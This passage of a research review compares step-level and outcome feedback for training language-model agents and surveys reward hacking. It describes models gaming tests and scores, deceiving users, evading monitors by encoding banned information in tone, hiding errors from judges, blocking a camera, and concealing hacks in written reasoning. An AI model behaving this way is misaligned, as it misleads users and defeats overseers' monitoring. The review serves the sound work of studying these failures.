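Adding iStar to RLOO raised success by 9.1 percentage points on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban. Its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the spread of either method's results, so only its lead on VisualSokoban is convincing. Liu and colleagues report each method's best score during training, which tends to favor methods with unstable results, so it is less likely that iStar won only because it was more stable at the end.

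Since iStar needs no step labels, these gains are evidence that better credit assignment can improve results even when the measure of success stays the same. The method needs an extra reward model, but most of the computation goes into generating trajectories. iStar reached RLOO's WebShop score in about half as many training steps, and Liu and colleagues found that it generally did better with the same number of GPU hours.

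Liu and colleagues also compared learned scores for every turn with learned scores for every token. With only the final result, the agent succeeded on 76.6% of WebShop tasks. Scoring every turn raised this to 89.1%, but scoring every token raised it only to 82.0%. On VisualSokoban, the success rates were 85.9% with only the final result, 93.0% with turn scores and 89.1% with token scores. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the scores came from the same source in each case, and more frequent scores were not always better. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to noise in the token scores.

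Results also depend on what the scores measure. Using VisualSokoban's built-in step penalties as step feedback raised success only to 87.5%. A penalty on every move encourages short solutions, but the agent can't tell from it which push trapped a box.

The gains were smaller in SOTOPIA, where two agents with private goals talk to each other in situations such as negotiations. GPT-4o rated how fully an agent achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. Liu and colleagues added iStar to GRPO, which also learns from final results, and trained Llama-3.1-8B. In the hard scenarios, the model's score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these as improvements of 14% and 48%, but they are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7% of the original scores. The 0.14-point gain is close to the variation between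 runs, while the 0.48-point gain is well above it.

The two dialogue experiments did not settle whether step feedback can help when the conversation partner reacts and only the outcome counts. SOTOPIA suggests that it can, at least if the step scores are derived from the outcome. DPO on whole conversations did substantially worse than GRPO on this task, so the training algorithm again mattered as well as the feedback.

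*SWEET-RL* (Zhou et al., 2025) studied a more cooperative kind of conversation, in which an agent works with a simulated person over several turns to write a program or design a web page. The agent's success depends only on the final product. During training, a second model, the critic, scores each of the agent's turns. The critic has access to information hidden from the agent, such as the reference solution, so it can judge whether a question or draft brings the agent closer to a successful product.

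With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, SWEET-RL improved success and win rates by about 6 percentage points over other multi-turn training methods, including DPO on whole conversations, and roughly matched GPT-4o. SWEET-RL's critic sees the reference solution, so the comparison varies what the critic knows as well as how often it gives feedback. Access to the solution is a practical advantage for developers who have one, but the 6-point gain is weak evidence of what more frequent feedback alone would achieve in open-ended conversations without a reference solution.

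## What unwanted behaviour does each kind of feedback encourage?

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way its developer would reject. Feedback rewards whatever makes the scored part look good, whether that is the end of an episode or each step, so the two kinds of feedback encourage different hacks.

### When only the ending counts

Training on final results makes every action in a successful episode more likely, including actions a supervisor would have stopped. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is trained to make a profit using a computer and discovers that it can extort money by emailing ransomware. If the developer scans outgoing code and penalises the agent when the scanner detects malware, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

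A judge who looks only at the profit would miss all of this. A supervisor who checks every step would reject a ransomware email if they recognised it, but might approve the compression, because compressing a file is normally harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it requires at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own.

A careful judge can also reward the wrong behaviour when it cannot see part of the episode. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs software by typing commands. The judge sees only a log, and the assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. An empty log may then mean that the installation failed silently or that the assistant never tried it.

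For example, suppose an installation works half the time. The user values a success at 3, a failure with a visible error at −1, a failure with a hidden error at −2, and not trying at 0. Leaving errors visible is then worth 1 on average to the user, and hiding them is worth 0.5. But a judge who sees an empty log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or didn't try. If the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, the empty log scores −0.4. Hiding errors then scores 1.3 on average, so the assistant learns to hide them. Leaving errors visible scores higher only if the judge puts the chance above 50%. In simulations of a similar task, Lang, Foote and colleagues found that the assistant switched behaviour at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

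In general, let $o(\tau)$ be the visible part of a trajectory, and let $B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))$ be the probability that the judge gives to $\tau'$ after seeing it. The judge then scores the trajectory at

$$R_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\,R(\tau'),$$

and training maximises the average of $R_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the true reward $R$. Write $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ for a policy's averages on the two measures, $E^+$ for the average amount by which the judge overrates its trajectories, and $E^-$ for the average amount by which the judge underrates them. By definition,

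$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

If training produces a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse, the left side must be larger for the trained policy than for the best one. Either $E^+$ has risen, which Lang, Foote and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ has fallen, which they call overjustification. They illustrate overjustification with an installation that normally leaves no message when it succeeds. If the judge tends to assume that no message means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work.

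Asking for judgements more often wouldn't solve this problem, since a judge who rated every step from the same log would have the same gaps in knowledge. One possible remedy is to build the judge's beliefs into the reward model. In four small test cases, ordinary training never produced the best policy, while this correction produced it in three, though Lang, Foote and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. The correction requires knowing what the judge believes, and even that may not be enough, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. The comparisons therefore can't show how much the user minds the hiding.

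### Showing the judge what happened next

A conversation often ends before its consequences appear. A shopper may be pleased with a chatbot's advice on buying a television until the television arrives. A judge who rates the finished conversation still has to guess how things will turn out, much like an annotator who rates a single turn, and the chatbot can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback given after the consequences are known would work better.

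Liang and colleagues' chatbots advised users on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot knew the features of three products, and the user had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, chose one product or none, and predicted what the user would find out afterwards. It also compared pairs of interactions, either before or after seeing this prediction. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons per task to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They measured true utility as 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the user's requirement. If the product did meet it, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the user paid.

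When chatbots were trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot told a user who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, although none did. When feedback came after a simulated outcome, satisfaction and utility rose together, and a chatbot trained this way told the user that none of the products had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, half for each version of Llama-3-8B. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants rated the chatbot again, and buyers finally chose whether to keep or return the product.

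| Measure | Feedback before the outcome | Feedback after the simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The honesty also carried over to other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, the model with later feedback scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the starting model and 0.43 for the model with immediate feedback.

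Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can be useful even when they are inaccurate. The simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so raising false hopes doesn't earn the chatbot a higher reward. A badly wrong simulator could still reward poor advice. These tasks also suited the method because one hidden fact settled whether a purchase was good, and the user learned it immediately. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation.

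### Approving steps without seeing their results

Farquhar and colleagues warn that feedback given after the consequences are known can reduce flattery and false promises, which take only one step, but also rewards any longer plan that produces an attractive outcome. They propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) instead.

Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action by its Q-value, which includes the rewards from later steps. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's approval:

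$$r^I(s_h,a_h) + r^A(s_h,a_h).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the action's results. The optimisation is short-sighted ("myopic") because rewards from later steps are never credited to earlier ones. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. When Wu and colleagues ignored later turns to save computation, their training was also short-sighted, but their judge compared the conversations so far and made no explicit forecast.

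In the first test environment, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Another model scores the tests for correctness but ignores how thorough they are. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, and the code then scores 0.5 against thorough tests and 1 against trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA rewards the first step only for the tests' own score, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no reason to make the tests easier, even if the overseer doesn't notice the hack.

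Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, ten times with each method. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse code, according to a separate set of thorough tests.

In the second environment, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to accept it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, such as by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When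 the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality, and the swap had no effect on it.

The third environment was a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The fully short-sighted agent didn't block the camera, but agents that optimised over enough later steps blocked it.

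In each environment, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, including the scores for individual steps. The difference in behaviour therefore came from whether training credited earlier steps with later rewards, and step feedback alone didn't prevent the hacks.

### What approval can depend on, and what it costs

MONA loses this protection if approval depends on actual results. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by the decision a frozen copy of the model made on it. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. Basing approval on a forecast from a powerful prediction market could have a similar effect. Traders might notice the signal, expect a high reward and drive up the approval score without the overseer learning why.

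Approvals are safest when overseers base them on how they predict they would finish the task themselves, but this also restricts the agent. In the earlier example, action $a$ leads to a result of 0.5, and action $b$ leads to a further choice between 0.6 and 0. An overseer who would choose at random after $b$ values it at 0.3 and so approves of $a$. The agent then gets 0.5, which is better than the overseer's own average of 0.4 but worse than the 0.6 available through $b$. This matches a theorem in *MONA* that the trained policy does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the true value of letting that expert take over. If approval instead equals the value under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy.

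The drawback is greatest when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. Training on results is safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. When the measure of success is flawed, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or a hack. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they considered hacks detectable and the stakes limited.

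Evidence on realistic approval is still limited. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) started from published results for a neural-network agent that, with ordinary training, hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath replaced perfect approval with the output of two small models that estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended or hacking behaviour. The best version never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might help. The lack of hacking is only weak evidence that this kind of approval prevents it, since an agent that usually fails at the task may be too poorly trained to find the hack.

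### How models game step scores

When training adds up the scores from a process reward model, a language model can raise its total by adding steps that score well but contribute nothing. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. Their reward model gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem and low scores to mistakes in the solution. With summed scores, the language model learned to discuss problems without solving them. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

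Their remedy is the method called PURE, which values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Their sum is 2.9 and their minimum 0.2. Adding three empty remarks that score 0.9 each raises the sum to 5.6 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. In practice, PURE replaces each score $r_i$ with

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and adds up the results. For a small $T$, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. With $T = 0.1$, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the total in the example is about 0.20 with or without the padding. Potential-based shaping also removes the reward for padding, because a step that changes nothing earns nothing.

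The following scores are averages over the five benchmarks, using the best version saved during each run.

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5 |
| Final answers only | 48.3 |
| Step scores only, minimum | 49.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Runs that used step scores reached the same accuracy as the run on final answers in about 30% as many training steps. Taking the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When the model trained on step scores alone, it eventually began replying with "Thank you" or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless phrase gets a high score even if no solution follows. Taking the minimum also favours such replies because each real solution step could lower the score.

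Checking final answers for a tenth of the problems kept the main run stable, but that check also has weaknesses. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in another run, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Hiding a shortcut instead of giving it up

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer may want to penalise any sign of cheating in it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. However, features of the solutions that suggest hacking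 became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, then the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have reported an improvement while the behaviour got worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a comparison from Google's report that suggests the penalty was the cause. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

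Models can also hide their reasons without such a penalty. In one run of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The model still signalled nationality through tone. They suspect the model already avoided the subject before this training.

### Is it safer to supervise the process?

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that developers should build AI systems from reasoning steps that people can understand and check, because systems optimised for results may learn to game them. Lightman and colleagues made a similar case for step labels in mathematics, arguing that they directly reward reasoning people endorse, whereas a final answer is only a proxy for good reasoning.

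The argument for feedback at every step is strongest when the user wants the steps themselves, as with a proof. Step labels did reduce faulty reasoning in experiments by Uesato and colleagues. An agent's written reasoning, however, is only evidence about why it acts, and Google's run shows that training on this evidence can make it less reliable. This is a reason to judge an agent's actions without penalizing its reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring.

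Step scores derived from final results, such as those of *Math-Shepherd* and iStar, help with credit assignment but keep the same incentives as feedback on the final result. In the programming task, code passes more often after trivial tests, so writing trivial tests would be labelled a good step if the labels were based on continuations. Judging steps independently of the final result can avoid this, but only if training doesn't also credit the step with later rewards.

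| Source of the step score | How later results reach the step | What can still pay off |
|---|---|---|
| Results of continuations | Through the score | Any plan that fools the final check |
| Independent judgement, with rewards added up over the episode | Through training | Harmless-looking steps that prepare a later hack |
| Independent forecast, optimised one step at a time | They don't | A single step that misleads the overseer |

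MONA belongs in the last row, so it offers no protection against single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. An agent could also write a persuasive but false explanation of why its next action will help. Farquhar and colleagues expect such hacks to be easier to catch than multi-step ones if developers keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.
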